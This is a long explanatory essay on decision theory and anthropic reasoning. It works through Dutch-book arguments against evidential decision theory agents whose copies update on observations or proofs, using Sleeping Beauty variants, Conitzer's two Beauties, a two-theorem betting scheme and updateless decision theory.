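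Nesov's problem has no bets and doesn't need copies, but the probabilities are the same as in Christiano's. Suppose the cases where the calculator showed "odd" are real copies in a large universe. If Q is even, 1% of the copies are in this group, and if Q is odd, 99% are. Someone who has updated on seeing "even" and then counts these copies gets 0.99 × 0.01 in favour of writing "even" and 0.01 × 0.99 in favour of writing "odd". These are equal, so they are indifferent, although "odd" is far better by the prior probabilities. The update and the count of copies cancel out here, whereas they reinforce each other in Christiano's bet.

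### A lottery ticket and a thousand copies

Finnveden also proposed a case in which the agent creates the copies itself. The agent has $10 and cares only about how much money a charity receives. It can donate the $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. The ticket pays $1 on average, so the agent should donate the money.

But the agent can also easily make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind. It considers a policy that Finnveden calls "buy and copy". Under this policy, it buys the ticket and makes no copies if the ticket loses. If the ticket wins, it donates the $100 and then makes 1,000 copies of itself in exactly the state of mind it is in now, as it wonders whether to adopt the policy.

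Under the self-indication assumption, the agent weights each result by how many agents would be in that state of mind. There would be 1,001 of them if the ticket wins and one if it loses:

P(win | buy and copy) = (0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91

The agent therefore expects the charity to get $91 if it adopts the policy and $10 if it doesn't. Under EDT it should adopt the policy.

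The copies don't increase the amount the charity receives. If 1,000 separate agents faced this choice and all adopted the policy, about ten would win and the charity would get about $1,000, when it could have had $10,000. The 91% figure is still accurate in one sense. Of the roughly 11,000 agents who would at some point wonder whether to adopt the policy, about 10,010 would be originals whose tickets win or copies made after a win.

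The ticket could pay out if two distant digits of pi are both 0. The agent would still lose only in expectation, because it can't rule out that the ticket will win. Finnveden later came to think that a similar scheme, combined with a Dutch book, works against agents that use the self-sampling assumption.

Only one ticket matters here, so the agent doesn't count any winnings twice. The respondent who defended the calculator bet agreed that buying the ticket is a mistake, but blamed it on EDT managing the news. On this view, a theory that uses counterfactuals, such as functional decision theory, would not recommend the policy, because making copies doesn't help the ticket win. When another participant asked whether EDT ever manages the news in this objectionable way without anthropic updating, the respondent mentioned XOR blackmail, where paying is evidence that there is no scandal.

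XOR blackmail involves no copies, so it supports the respondent's view that the fault is not only in anthropic updating. But in both cases, choosing a policy by the prior probabilities would also prevent the mistake.

DiGiovanni's advice to commit in advance is harder to follow in the lottery case. With the calculator, the agent knows when it hasn't looked yet, so while its probability for X is still 0.5, it can commit to refusing. In the lottery case, the agent is already choosing a policy, but it can't tell whether the draw has happened yet, because it might be one of the copies made after a win. A commitment would help only if the agent made it earlier, in a state of mind that none of the copies would share.

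## Copies who prove different theorems

The calculator bet alone gives the bookie a profit only on average. In a paper first published in 2015, Conitzer found a pair of bets that makes that profit certain. Those bets are on coin tosses, but in 2026 Finnveden proposed a version in which the copies bet on theorems and learn by proving them.

### Sleeping Beauty

Conitzer started from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she remembers nothing of Monday. She can't tell which day it is when she wakes. Halfers think she should give heads a credence of 1/2 on waking, since she would have woken either way. Thirders think it should be 1/3, since over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

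Whether a bookie can exploit Beauty depends on her decision rule as well as her credence. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock imagined a bookie who sells her a $15 ticket on Sunday that pays $30 on tails, and at each awakening a $10 ticket that pays $20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT thinks every ticket is fair and loses $5 however the coin lands. A halfer who follows EDT refuses the later ticket. She assumes that if the coin landed tails she would buy it at both awakenings, so buying would gain her $10 on heads but lose her $20 on tails.

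Other bets work against a thirder who follows EDT. Suppose the Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Beauty again loses $5 either way. She thinks the later bet breaks even, because

(1/3) × (−20) + (2/3) × (2 × 5) = 0

so the bookie only has to improve the terms slightly. As with the calculator, she counts the extra awakening twice, in her probability for tails and in her winnings. The philosopher Rachael Briggs published this book in 2010, along with a proof that EDT halfers and CDT thirders are safe from Dutch books.

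### Two Beauties with one bank account

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer dropped this assumption. In one version there are two Beauties who think alike, White, who sleeps in a white room, and Black, who sleeps in a black room. The experimenters wake only White with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. The two can't communicate. They share a bank account, and each wants it to hold as much as possible.

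On Sunday a bookie sells each of them a $10 ticket that pays $21 if only one of them wakes. On Monday, anyone who wakes can buy a $24 ticket that pays $33 if both are awake.

| | Sunday tickets | Monday tickets | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only White wakes | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| Only Black wakes | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| Both wake | −$20 | +$18 | −$2 |

The Sunday tickets gain $1 on average, so both Beauties buy them. When White wakes on Monday, she can rule out that only Black woke, so her credence that both are awake rises to 2/3. If she takes Black's decision to match her own, buying the Monday ticket is worth

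(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +$4

She buys it, and Black reasons the same way. The account loses $2 in every case. If White followed CDT, she would treat Black's decision as fixed and value her own ticket at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −$2, so she would refuse.

As of Sunday, a policy of buying the Monday tickets loses $3 on average. White thinks it gains $4 because she counts Black's winnings if both wake but leaves out Black's loss if only Black wakes, since she has ruled that case out.

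Conitzer's main version has a single Beauty, who always wakes twice. One room is white or black, and the other is grey or the opposite colour. She never wakes twice in a room of the same colour, so halfers and thirders agree on her credences, and being a halfer no longer protects her from a Dutch book. Conitzer suggests that a CDT thirder might explain this by saying that an EDT halfer makes two mistakes in the original puzzle, which cancel out. She gives too little probability to the case with more awakenings, then counts her winnings in that case more than once. When the rooms have different colours, her probabilities are right and only the overcounting remains.

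Schwarz had already questioned Briggs's proof in 2011, in *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, using an example with the same probabilities. An agent gives one possible world a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each. It will then learn one of two things about where it is, and either one will let it rule out one of the less likely worlds, so its probability for the likeliest world will rise to 2/3. Beforehand, it considers a bet fair if it loses $3 in that world and wins $3 in the others. Afterwards, it considers a bet fair if it wins $2 in that world and loses $4 in the others. If it takes both bets, it loses $1 in every world.

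Gallow stresses in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that updating is guaranteed to be safe only when the things an agent might learn exclude each other. "White is awake" and "Black is awake" can both be true, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

White's own credences are consistent, however. Schwarz's agent knows in advance that its probability will rise to 2/3, but White has a 1/4 chance of sleeping through Monday, and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. She can be exploited only because she adds Black's bets to her own.

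### Whether White's choice is evidence about Black's

White could escape by deciding that her choice in a white room is no evidence about what Black does in a black one. Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we become more confident that she would be kind to people on her right too. We would need a special reason to think otherwise, such as poor hearing in her right ear.

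Someone could add such a reason to the story. For example, a brain scan might show that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to make decisions in white and black rooms. But the scan could equally show that the colour of the room has no influence on her decisions, and the argument against EDT needs only one case in which the bets succeed. The Beauties also don't have to be certain that they will decide alike. White will buy the ticket as long as her buying it raises the probability that Black buys one by more than 33 percentage points.

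The bookie has no unfair advantage either. Two bookies who share an account can each sleep and wake alongside one of the Beauties, so that neither bookie knows more than the Beauty they accompany. The Beauties can also know the whole plan from the start.

Conitzer is less sure that a certain loss for two people shows that either is irrational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who each act rationally can both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But White and Black, unlike the prisoners, want exactly the same thing. Another reason for doubt is that only the joint account is certain to lose. White makes $11 on her own ticket if she sleeps through Monday.

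### Betting on two theorems

Finnveden had cited Conitzer's result as a reason for EDT agents not to update on observations, but had left open whether they could safely update on mathematical reasoning. In a later comment on Christiano's calculator post, Finnveden gave an example suggesting that they couldn't, and in May 2026 turned it into a Dutch book.

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two mathematical statements. The agent gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent. X is the statement that both are true, so its probability is 0.25. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y₁ and the other half try to prove Y₂. Every copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, so a copy that fails learns that its statement is false. No copy has time to try both statements or learns the other copies' results. As with the calculator, the agent cares about the copies' total winnings. Since the two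 groups are the same size, we can consider just one copy from each.

A copy that proves Y₁ raises its probability for X to 0.5. The three updating rules that gave different answers in the calculator case agree here, because the same number of copies prove Y₁ whether Y₂ is true or false, and none prove it if Y₁ is false. The narrowest rule, which kept the agent from taking the calculator bet, therefore does not protect the agent here.

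The copy should now think a bet on X at even odds is fair. But suppose it takes its decision to match that of a copy that has proved Y₂. If X is true, both copies have proofs and both bet. If X is false, only the copy that proved Y₁ bets. It will therefore risk up to $2 to win $1:

0.5 × (2 × 1) − 0.5 × 2 = 0

The pair would lose an average of $0.50 by betting at these odds, judged by the probabilities they had before trying to prove anything.

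To make the loss certain, the bookie makes two offers:

- Before the copies start work, each can take a bet in which it pays $1 if X is true and receives $1.10 if only its own statement is true.
- After finding a proof, a copy can take a bet in which it receives $0.70 if X is true and pays $1.20 if only its own statement is true.

Neither bet pays anything if the copy's own statement is false.

When a copy considers the first offer, it sees a probability of 0.25 that both statements are true, in which case both copies pay $1. There is also a probability of 0.25 that only Y₁ is true and 0.25 that only Y₂ is true, and in each of these cases one copy receives $1.10. For the pair, accepting is worth

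0.25 × (−2) + 0.25 × 1.10 + 0.25 × 1.10 = +$0.05

Both copies accept. A copy that then proves Y₁ has only two cases left. Either both copies have proofs and would receive $0.70 each, or it is the only one with a proof and would pay $1.20. The second offer is worth

0.5 × (2 × 0.70) − 0.5 × 1.20 = +$0.10

The copy accepts again. The bet it already holds doesn't change this comparison, but it makes the second offer look like a way to reduce the loss. Now that X is twice as likely, the copy expects the pair to lose $0.45 on average from the first bets alone, or $0.35 in total if it accepts the second offer.

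Each copy ends up with the following.

| | First bet | Second bet | Total | Total with a $0.01 entry fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements are true | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.31 |
| Only its own statement is true | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 | −$0.11 |
| Its own statement is false | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$0.01 |

This is a weak Dutch book, because no copy ever gains but a copy whose own statement is false breaks even. The bookie can make the loss strict by charging each copy $0.01 to take the first bet. The copies still accept, because that bet is worth $0.025 to each of them.

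Each copy now loses money on its own bets in every case, unlike White, who profits if she stays asleep. Nobody could explain this loss as one copy paying so that another could gain.

The agent's mistake, if it is one, shows up when we value the second offer before anyone has proved anything:

0.25 × 1.40 − 0.25 × 1.20 − 0.25 × 1.20 = −$0.25

The first term covers the case where both statements are true, and the others cover the cases where only one is. A copy that proves Y₁ drops the case where only Y₂ is true, and a copy that proves Y₂ drops the case where only Y₁ is true. Both keep the full $1.40, so the gain appears in both copies' calculations, while each loss appears in only one.

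### Information and foresight

The bookie doesn't need to know any mathematics that the copies don't. Each copy can deal with a separate bookie, who sees its proof and knows nothing about the other statement until someone settles it. The bookie makes the second offer whenever a copy finds a proof. The copy could follow this rule itself, so it learns nothing new from the offer. At the start, all four combinations of true and false are open possibilities, though only one is consistent with mathematics, and the copies lose in all four once the fee is included.

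The bookie can use Demski's method against CDT and make the second offer to every copy with a proof. A copy that knows this plan still accepts both offers, because refusing the first bet would only give up $0.05. Knowing the plan would help if the bookie made the second offer only to copies that had taken the first bet. A copy would then see that the two bets together lose the pair $0.20 on average, even before the fee, and would refuse the first.

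A copy that could commit in advance at no cost would commit to refusing the second offer and keep the gain from the first. DiGiovanni gives the same advice about the calculator, but denies in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that a guaranteed loss shows the later decision to be wrong for an agent that hasn't committed. On this view, a copy that has proved Y₁ has no reason to care about losses in a case where Y₁ is false, since no such case exists. But the copy accepted both bets knowing their combined effect, so its loss is harder to excuse than one caused by a hidden offer.

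The bets also work if copies sometimes fail to prove true statements. The bookie can call off the first bet for any copy that finds no proof. A copy with a proof then faces the same two bets as before, and one without a proof loses only its cent. The second offer becomes less attractive, because fewer copies win if X is true, but the bookie can adjust the terms.

### Which copies the agent counts

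An agent that cares only about its own money values the second offer at

0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −$0.25

and refuses it. A CDT agent also refuses, even if it cares about every copy. So does an EDT agent that takes its decision to match only those of copies that proved the same theorem. If the agent has proved Y₁, those copies all win or lose together, so each is worth −$0.25. One commenter pointed out that such an agent would accept even odds on X and nothing worse, as it should.

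The last of these agents needs a reason to ignore copies that proved the other theorem. Conitzer's argument about the coloured rooms also applies here. If the copies run the same program, and each has one proof and a probability of 0.5 for X, it is hard to see why the name of the theorem should affect whether they accept.

The agent could think that the match is far from perfect. Suppose its accepting the second offer raises the probability that a copy with the other proof accepts by only 20 percentage points. It would refuse the terms above, but the bookie can change them:

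- In the first bet, the copy pays $1.05 if X is true and receives $1.10 if only its own statement is true.
- In the second, it receives $1.00 if X is true and pays $1.15 if only its own statement is true.

The second bet is now worth 0.5 × (1.2 × 1.00) − 0.5 × 1.15 = +$0.025. The copy accepts both bets and loses $0.05 if it finds a proof, whether or not the other statement is true. Each copy still values the first bet at more than a cent, so the bookie can charge the entry fee again. The same method works for any positive correlation, but the bookie's profit shrinks as the correlation weakens.

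The problem can also arise without conditional probabilities. If an agent that follows functional decision theory has updated on its proof and thinks the same procedure decides for both groups, it also values the second offer at +$0.10. Finnveden doubts that functional decision theory obviously does better than EDT here. JesseClifton, who defended the calculator bet, suggested moving to a theory based on counterfactuals while continuing to update, but that alone wouldn't stop an agent from accepting these two bets.

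DiGiovanni draws a different lesson from Conitzer's case. Critics of updating often recommend the narrowest rule because it prevents double counting when an agent's copies share its exact evidence and decide as it does. Conitzer's Beauties decide alike but have different evidence, so the rule doesn't prevent double counting in their case.

The rule can also fail when people have the same evidence but may decide differently. DiGiovanni imagines ten people in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Suppose anyone in red can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who follows the narrowest rule still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after getting a jacket. If she cares only about her own money, she values the bet at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = +$2 and takes it. But before the toss, a policy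 of taking it was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25 to her. The loss is expected rather than certain, but she would have avoided it by treating her jacket as evidence for tails.

### Whether a proof differs from an observation

Finnveden thinks updating on proofs causes less trouble than updating on observations. For proofs to cause trouble, the agent has to see itself as correlated with others that proved something different, which the calculator bet doesn't require. Cases where an agent has proved half of a conjunction are also rarer than cases where it has unreliable evidence. Finnveden knows of no purely mathematical counterpart to the lottery scheme, in which the agent makes copies of itself after a win.

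The commenter who noticed the similarity to Conitzer's bets saw no important difference between proof and observation. Waking in the white room corresponds to proving Y₁, and waking in the black room to proving Y₂. The main difference is that Y₁ and Y₂ can both be false, whereas at least one Beauty always wakes. The statements don't have to be mathematical. Y₁ could be a claim about the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, and Y₂ a claim about the density of ordinary matter. If half of the copies run a decisive experiment on Y₁ and the other half run one on Y₂, the bookie can offer the same bets.

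The arithmetic supports the commenter. The +$0.10 depends on the copy's probability for X and on who else will accept, not on how the copy reached that probability. But an agent can't treat all reasoning like an experiment whose result it could have ignored, because it has to do some reasoning before it has any usable probabilities. Another reader asked whether someone persuaded by the argument against updating could still learn mathematics and think of new hypotheses, or would have to freeze those beliefs too.

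One respondent tried to separate the reasoning an agent needs from the reasoning that makes it exploitable. In the example, one copy knows Y₁ and its counterpart knows Y₂, yet both can reason by EDT and recognise that their decisions match, so neither theorem can be essential to that reasoning. The beliefs an agent needs to begin reasoning this way must therefore be ones that both copies share, which leaves no difference in those beliefs for a bookie to exploit.

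Finnveden replied that this works only if all correlated agents start from the same core beliefs, which seems unlikely. Suppose two agents build their initial probabilities from different lists of sentences they consider important. They might disagree about Y₁ and Y₂ at first and still make similar decisions. Each could then count the other's winnings in the same lopsided way while working out its starting probabilities. If they finished this work before any betting began, their probabilities would not change between bets, so nobody could Dutch-book them over time. Finnveden still sees the double counting as a bad sign, and doubts that a realistic agent could settle all its starting probabilities in advance. If it refined them as it went along, a bookie might exploit the changes.

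### Other bettors elsewhere

Another respondent asked for a concrete example of someone extracting money from such an agent, and later argued that the agent wouldn't accept the second offer. In a very large universe, agents like this one must often bet on questions they know little about. If this agent's decision is evidence about theirs, the agent should count their winnings too. It doesn't know which mathematical claims they are betting on or which of those claims are true, so it has to judge their bets as it would have judged its own before finding a proof.

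Suppose one distant pair of copies faces the same offers on two other theorems. Accepting the second offer is worth +$0.10 for the agent's own pair, but it is evidence that the distant pair will accept, which is worth −$0.25. The total is −$0.15, so the agent refuses. With many such pairs, the agent's own proof makes almost no difference to its choice. The same could be true of an agent that expects similar offers about new theorems later, if it takes its present choice as evidence of its future ones.

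Finnveden thought this might be right but found it unsatisfying. The agent refuses only because there happen to be enough other bettors. If its own stakes were more than two and a half times the combined stakes of all the distant pairs, it would accept, which Finnveden considers wrong however high the stakes. An agent that had reason to believe there were only two copies, on two isolated computers, would also accept.

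The respondent answered that the exception would matter only in an extreme situation, since an agent will probably always suspect there are more bettors it hasn't thought of. For such a situation, the respondent imagined dividing the agent into four parts, one for each combination of true and false, that don't care about each other's money. If the only available bet was on X, the part that believed in X would stake its quarter of the agent's wealth at any odds, and the other three would refuse. The respondent admitted that this sounded "a bit like an epicycle", one of the extra circles that astronomers once added to rescue their models of the planets.

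## Which assumption to give up

An agent loses money on the two theorems because it updates on its proof, adds up the money of all the copies, and expects copies with the other proof to choose as it does. If it stops doing any one of these, it refuses the second offer, in which a copy with a proof receives $0.70 if both statements are true and pays $1.20 if only its own is true.

| How the agent decides | Value of the second offer |
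|---|---|
| Updates and counts every copy that has a proof | 0.5 × 1.40 − 0.5 × 1.20 = +$0.10 |
| Keeps its prior probabilities | 0.25 × 1.40 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −$0.25 |
| Updates but counts only its own money | 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −$0.25 |
| Updates but ignores copies with the other proof | 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −$0.25 |
| Updates and follows CDT | 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −$0.25 |

Each way out costs the agent something elsewhere.

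### Choosing by the prior probabilities

Christiano would give up updating. The usual arguments for updating are about how an agent should bet. They rest on counting the observers who would have the same evidence in each possible case, or on a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't update. Christiano accepts what these arguments imply about betting. But an EDT agent that keeps its prior probabilities and adds up its copies' winnings already bets at the right odds in the calculator case, so it doesn't need to update as well.

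This is a version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. As Demski and colleagues define it, the agent responds to an observation o with the act a that maximises

E(U | the agent does a when it observes o)

where the expectation uses the prior probabilities. The observation includes everything the agent remembers, so the agent can still make use of a proof. Suppose that after it has proved Y₁, a bookie offers it a $1 ticket on Y₁ for $0.90. It can find a proof only if Y₁ is true, so a plan to buy is worth 0.5 × 0.10 = +$0.05, and it buys. Updating would give the same answer here. The two methods differ on the second offer, because an updateless copy that has proved Y₁ still counts the $1.20 that its counterpart would lose if only Y₂ were true.

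In 2010 Dai proposed that the agent choose a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. No bookie can make such an agent lose for certain. The agent could refuse every bet, which has an expected value of zero, so the policy it picks must have an expected value of at least zero under its prior probabilities. A policy that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value. This holds for any number of copies that share their money, whatever they have proved and however closely their decisions match.

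Dai made the change because an agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an experimenter who asks an agent to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will probably press red, it should press red too, and ends up with $5. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of agents that forget, gives a similar game and points out that raising the top prize can make the shortfall arbitrarily large.

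Demski and colleagues show that an agent choosing a whole policy never strictly prefers to modify itself if payoffs depend only on how it behaves. A modification could only make it do things it could have chosen anyway. An EDT agent would pay $10 for a commitment to refuse XOR blackmail, but an agent choosing a whole policy has no reason to. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying, because nobody could build a powerful agent that settles its response to every situation in a single calculation. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. For agents that choose one response at a time, the matching result needs the extra assumption that they don't get stuck as the agent with the red button does.

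Mathematics makes the problem worse, because an agent has to do some mathematics to get its prior probabilities and must then keep using them. An earlier example involved an agent that gave a 25% chance to a huge number N being a square that leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4. Suppose it adopts this prior and later proves that no square leaves such a remainder. A predictor now asks it for $1. The predictor's rule was to give the agent $10 if N turned out to be such a square, as long as the agent would pay $1 otherwise. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

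0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = +$1.75

The updateless agent pays the dollar even though it has proved that it could never have received the $10. An EDT agent that updates on the proof does not pay.

This is not a Dutch book by the standard used so far, because the agent had not ruled out the winning case when it formed its prior. But the predictor could make a similar request for every other impossible case in the prior, and a prior formed after little thought will contain many. The agent could think longer before forming its prior, but it would then be updating on whatever it proved in the meantime.

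A more modest proposal is to treat updatelessness as a change an agent makes to itself when it foresees that updating will cost it money. Before starting its proof, an EDT agent could commit to refusing the second offer, while still relying on everything it had proved up to then. This protects it from bookies who arrive later. But the proposal doesn't specify how the agent should treat a hypothesis it first thinks of after the change, since its old prior gave that hypothesis no probability.

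### Credences about which copy one is

Another option is to keep updating but change the credences an agent has about its own place among the copies. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued that Sleeping Beauty should be a halfer if she follows EDT and a thirder if she follows CDT. Let Cr(W) be her credence in a possible world W, leaving aside the question of which day it is. Let N(W) be the number of times she wakes in that world, and X(W) her gain there from a single bet. An EDT halfer counts her winnings at every awakening, so she accepts the bet if

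Σ Cr(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0

A CDT thirder counts only the bet in front of her, but her credence in each world is proportional to Cr(W) · N(W), so she accepts the same bets. Both weight each world by its number of awakenings only once. For the ticket that Hitchcock's bookie sells at each awakening, the sum is 0.5 × 1 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −$5, so both refuse it.

Briggs proves that this way of betting is safe by imagining a second bettor who bets only once in each world, with stakes scaled by the number of awakenings. This bettor updates in the ordinary way and so can't be Dutch-booked, but any Dutch book against Beauty would also give one against this bettor.

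The pairing stops working when Beauty sees something different each time she wakes. In a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, a second coin determines whether she sees red paper on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday, or the reverse. The order is independent of the first coin, but a halfer who sees red can rule out the case where the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper is blue. Three equally likely cases remain, two of them tails, so on the usual version of halfing her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

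If Beauty also expects to bet the same way on seeing blue, she now bets like an EDT thirder, so the bets that exploit EDT thirders also exploit her. Conitzer explains that Briggs's proof would still work if Beauty's choice on seeing red gave her no evidence about her choice on seeing blue. Her winnings from the blue awakening would then be the same whether she accepted or refused the bet on seeing red, so they would cancel out of the comparison.

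Some halfers reject the step to 1/3. Conitzer considers a rule that keeps the halfer at 1/2 in Titelbaum's variant, but the rule gives the usual credences in Conitzer's own version with white, black and grey rooms, so the Dutch book in that version still succeeds. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that the coloured-paper argument for 1/3 treats overlapping events as mutually exclusive. Zhang also argues that CDT is the wrong theory for this puzzle. If so, thirders would be open to a Dutch book. None of this helps the copies with different theorems, because the halfer and thirder rules give them the same credences.

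Beauty can also lose on average in a single choice. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Left pays $5 on heads and Right pays $2 at each awakening on tails. Before the toss, Left is worth 0.5 × 5 = $2.50 and Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × 2 = $2. An EDT thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = $1.67 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = $2.67, so she chooses Right. A halfer correctly chooses Left, but the paper gives another case, with two kinds of evidence, in which an EDT halfer takes an option worth $1.33 instead of one worth $2.

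In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised Briggs's pairing to any decision problem that a single forgetful agent might face, according to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023). The plan that looks best in advance still looks acceptable at every later point, both to an EDT agent with halfer credences and to a CDT agent with thirder credences. Worse plans may look acceptable too.

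In Tewolde and colleagues' work, an EDT agent treats its choice as evidence only about choices it makes in situations it can't tell apart from the present one. A copy that has proved Y₁ knows it isn't one that has proved Y₂, so it treats the other copy's choice as fixed and refuses the second offer. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that these versions of EDT and CDT agree whenever the agent can't meet the same situation twice. The restricted EDT agent therefore avoids the two-theorem bets because it makes the same choices as a CDT agent.

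### Counting fewer copies

An agent that cares only about its own money refuses the second offer, but its selfishness makes its preferences change when it learns which copy it is. Christiano imagines splitting an agent into copies A and B, each with a button. A's button costs A $1 and gives B $2, while B's button does nothing. Before either copy knows its letter, a policy of pressing is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = +$0.50 to each. Once A sees its letter, it prefers to keep its dollar. The copies would therefore pay up to $0.50 each for a binding agreement to press. If they cared about each other, they could get the same result without paying. Becoming selfish also can't protect an agent whose only aim is to raise money for a charity, because it would have to give up that aim.

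An agent could instead keep caring about the other copies but stop treating its choice as evidence about copies with different information. It would then do worse in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An EDT agent expects its twin to choose as it does, so it cooperates. But an agent that didn't treat its choice as evidence about a twin with different information would defect if the experimenter painted the twin's room a different colour. The twin would defect too, and each would get $1,000.

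Conitzer suggests restricting EDT more broadly, so that it applies to evidence about things like brain lesions and predictors but not to evidence about similar decisions, though he doubts that anyone could draw this distinction coherently. A predictor who runs a copy of the agent's program belongs to both categories, since the prediction is itself a decision by a similar agent.

### Causal choice after updating

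A CDT agent can update on its proof and care about every copy without accepting the second offer, because it treats the other copies' choices as fixed. It still needs the right credences about its own place among them, since Hitchcock's bets exploit a CDT halfer. In the certificate argument, it also loses money for certain if a predictor runs a copy of its program while the agent is unsure what it will do.

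CDT can also leave a forgetful agent stuck with a bad plan. In a simplified version of a game from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent makes the same choice up to twice and can't remember whether it has chosen before. It wins $5 if it goes left the first time and right the second, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it plans to go straight ahead every time. A CDT agent has no reason to change one choice to left or right, because it would still go straight ahead at the other and win nothing. An EDT agent expects any change to apply both times, so it has reason to toss a coin between left and right, which would give it a 1/4 chance of $5, worth $1.25. A CDT agent that already planned to toss the coin would have no reason to change that plan either, so how well it does depends on the plan it starts with.

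### Functional decision theory with and without updating

An agent that follows functional decision theory counts copies too, but it does so by asking what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory as

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's beliefs, G is a diagram of what depends on what, and x is what the agent observes. An EDT or CDT agent conditions P on x. The functional agent leaves P unchanged and uses x only to identify which output to vary, namely the one its procedure gives on observing x.

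In the calculator bet, all the copies that saw "true" run the same procedure on the same input. At the original probability of 0.5, accepting loses the copies about $4.5N on average, so a functional agent refuses. But if it first updates to 0.99 and then varies the output for all these copies, it calculates the same +$0.88N as the EDT agent and accepts. It counts the calculator's display twice, even though it doesn't use evidential probabilities to connect the copies.

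The two-theorem bets are less clear-cut because the copies have different inputs, since one has proved Y₁ and the other Y₂. An agent that has updated accepts the second offer only if the two outputs vary together in its diagram, and the theory has no general rule for drawing the diagram. An agent that hasn't updated refuses either way, because the offer is worth −$0.25 to the pair if the outputs vary together and −$0.125 if only its own output varies.

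It is also unclear whether a proof belongs in the observation x or in the agent's beliefs P, which already include probabilities for mathematical facts such as the value of 6288 + 1048. If the agent treats the proof as an observation, it leaves P unchanged and refuses the second offer. If it treats the proof as a correction to P, it has updated and may accept.

Replacing EDT with functional decision theory therefore prevents these losses only if the agent also stops updating, and an EDT agent that stops updating avoids them without the replacement. But updating alone doesn't cause the losses, since a CDT agent updates and refuses both bets. An agent takes the losing bets when it updates and also counts the winnings of other agents whose choices vary with its own.

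### Whether a loss over time shows irrationality

All of this assumes that an agent should want to avoid the loss. In the Dutch book on two theorems, the agent takes the bets at different times, and philosophers disagree about whether losing to such a book is irrational.

Patrick Maher and Isaac Levi object that the agent will foresee the Dutch book. In the medical-test example, the agent loses $0.10 because it plans to update to 0.6 instead of 0.8 and so sells a ticket back too cheaply. If it knows it will do this, it can refuse to buy the bookie's three tickets.

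Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that this works only if the bookie makes no further offers. Suppose the bookie waits, and after a positive result offers the agent $0.60 to issue a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is ill. The agent will accept, because $0.60 will seem fair by then. Before the test, the agent can see that such a ticket would be worth $0.80. So it expects to lose $0.20 with probability 0.5, or $0.10 on average, even if it refuses the first three tickets. If the bookie adds a small bonus to every trade, the agent does better by making all of them, and it knowingly accepts a certain loss. The bookie's later offer is credible because a bookie who updates correctly is glad to pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $0.80.

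The two-theorem bets also work on an agent who foresees them, if the bookie makes the second offer to every copy with a proof. The bookies again have a good reason to make that offer, because a bookie who has seen one copy's proof of Y₁ expects to make 0.5 × 1.20 − 0.5 × 0.70 = $0.25 from that copy.

But the copies update correctly, unlike the agent in Skyrms's example. A copy's credence in X starts at 0.25 and is equally likely to rise to 0.5 or fall to 0, so on average it stays the same. Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal self-doubt, such as when an agent's present credence differs from the credence it expects to have later. The copies don't doubt their future credences in this way, but if they could, they would change in advance the choice they will make with those credences.

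Skyrms agreed with Maher and Levi that rationality doesn't always require an agent to avoid these losses. For example, Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him sure it was safe to sail closer. He could have made this change of mind fit the rule for updating by deciding in advance that hearing the song would be proof of safety, but Skyrms's argument doesn't imply that he should have.

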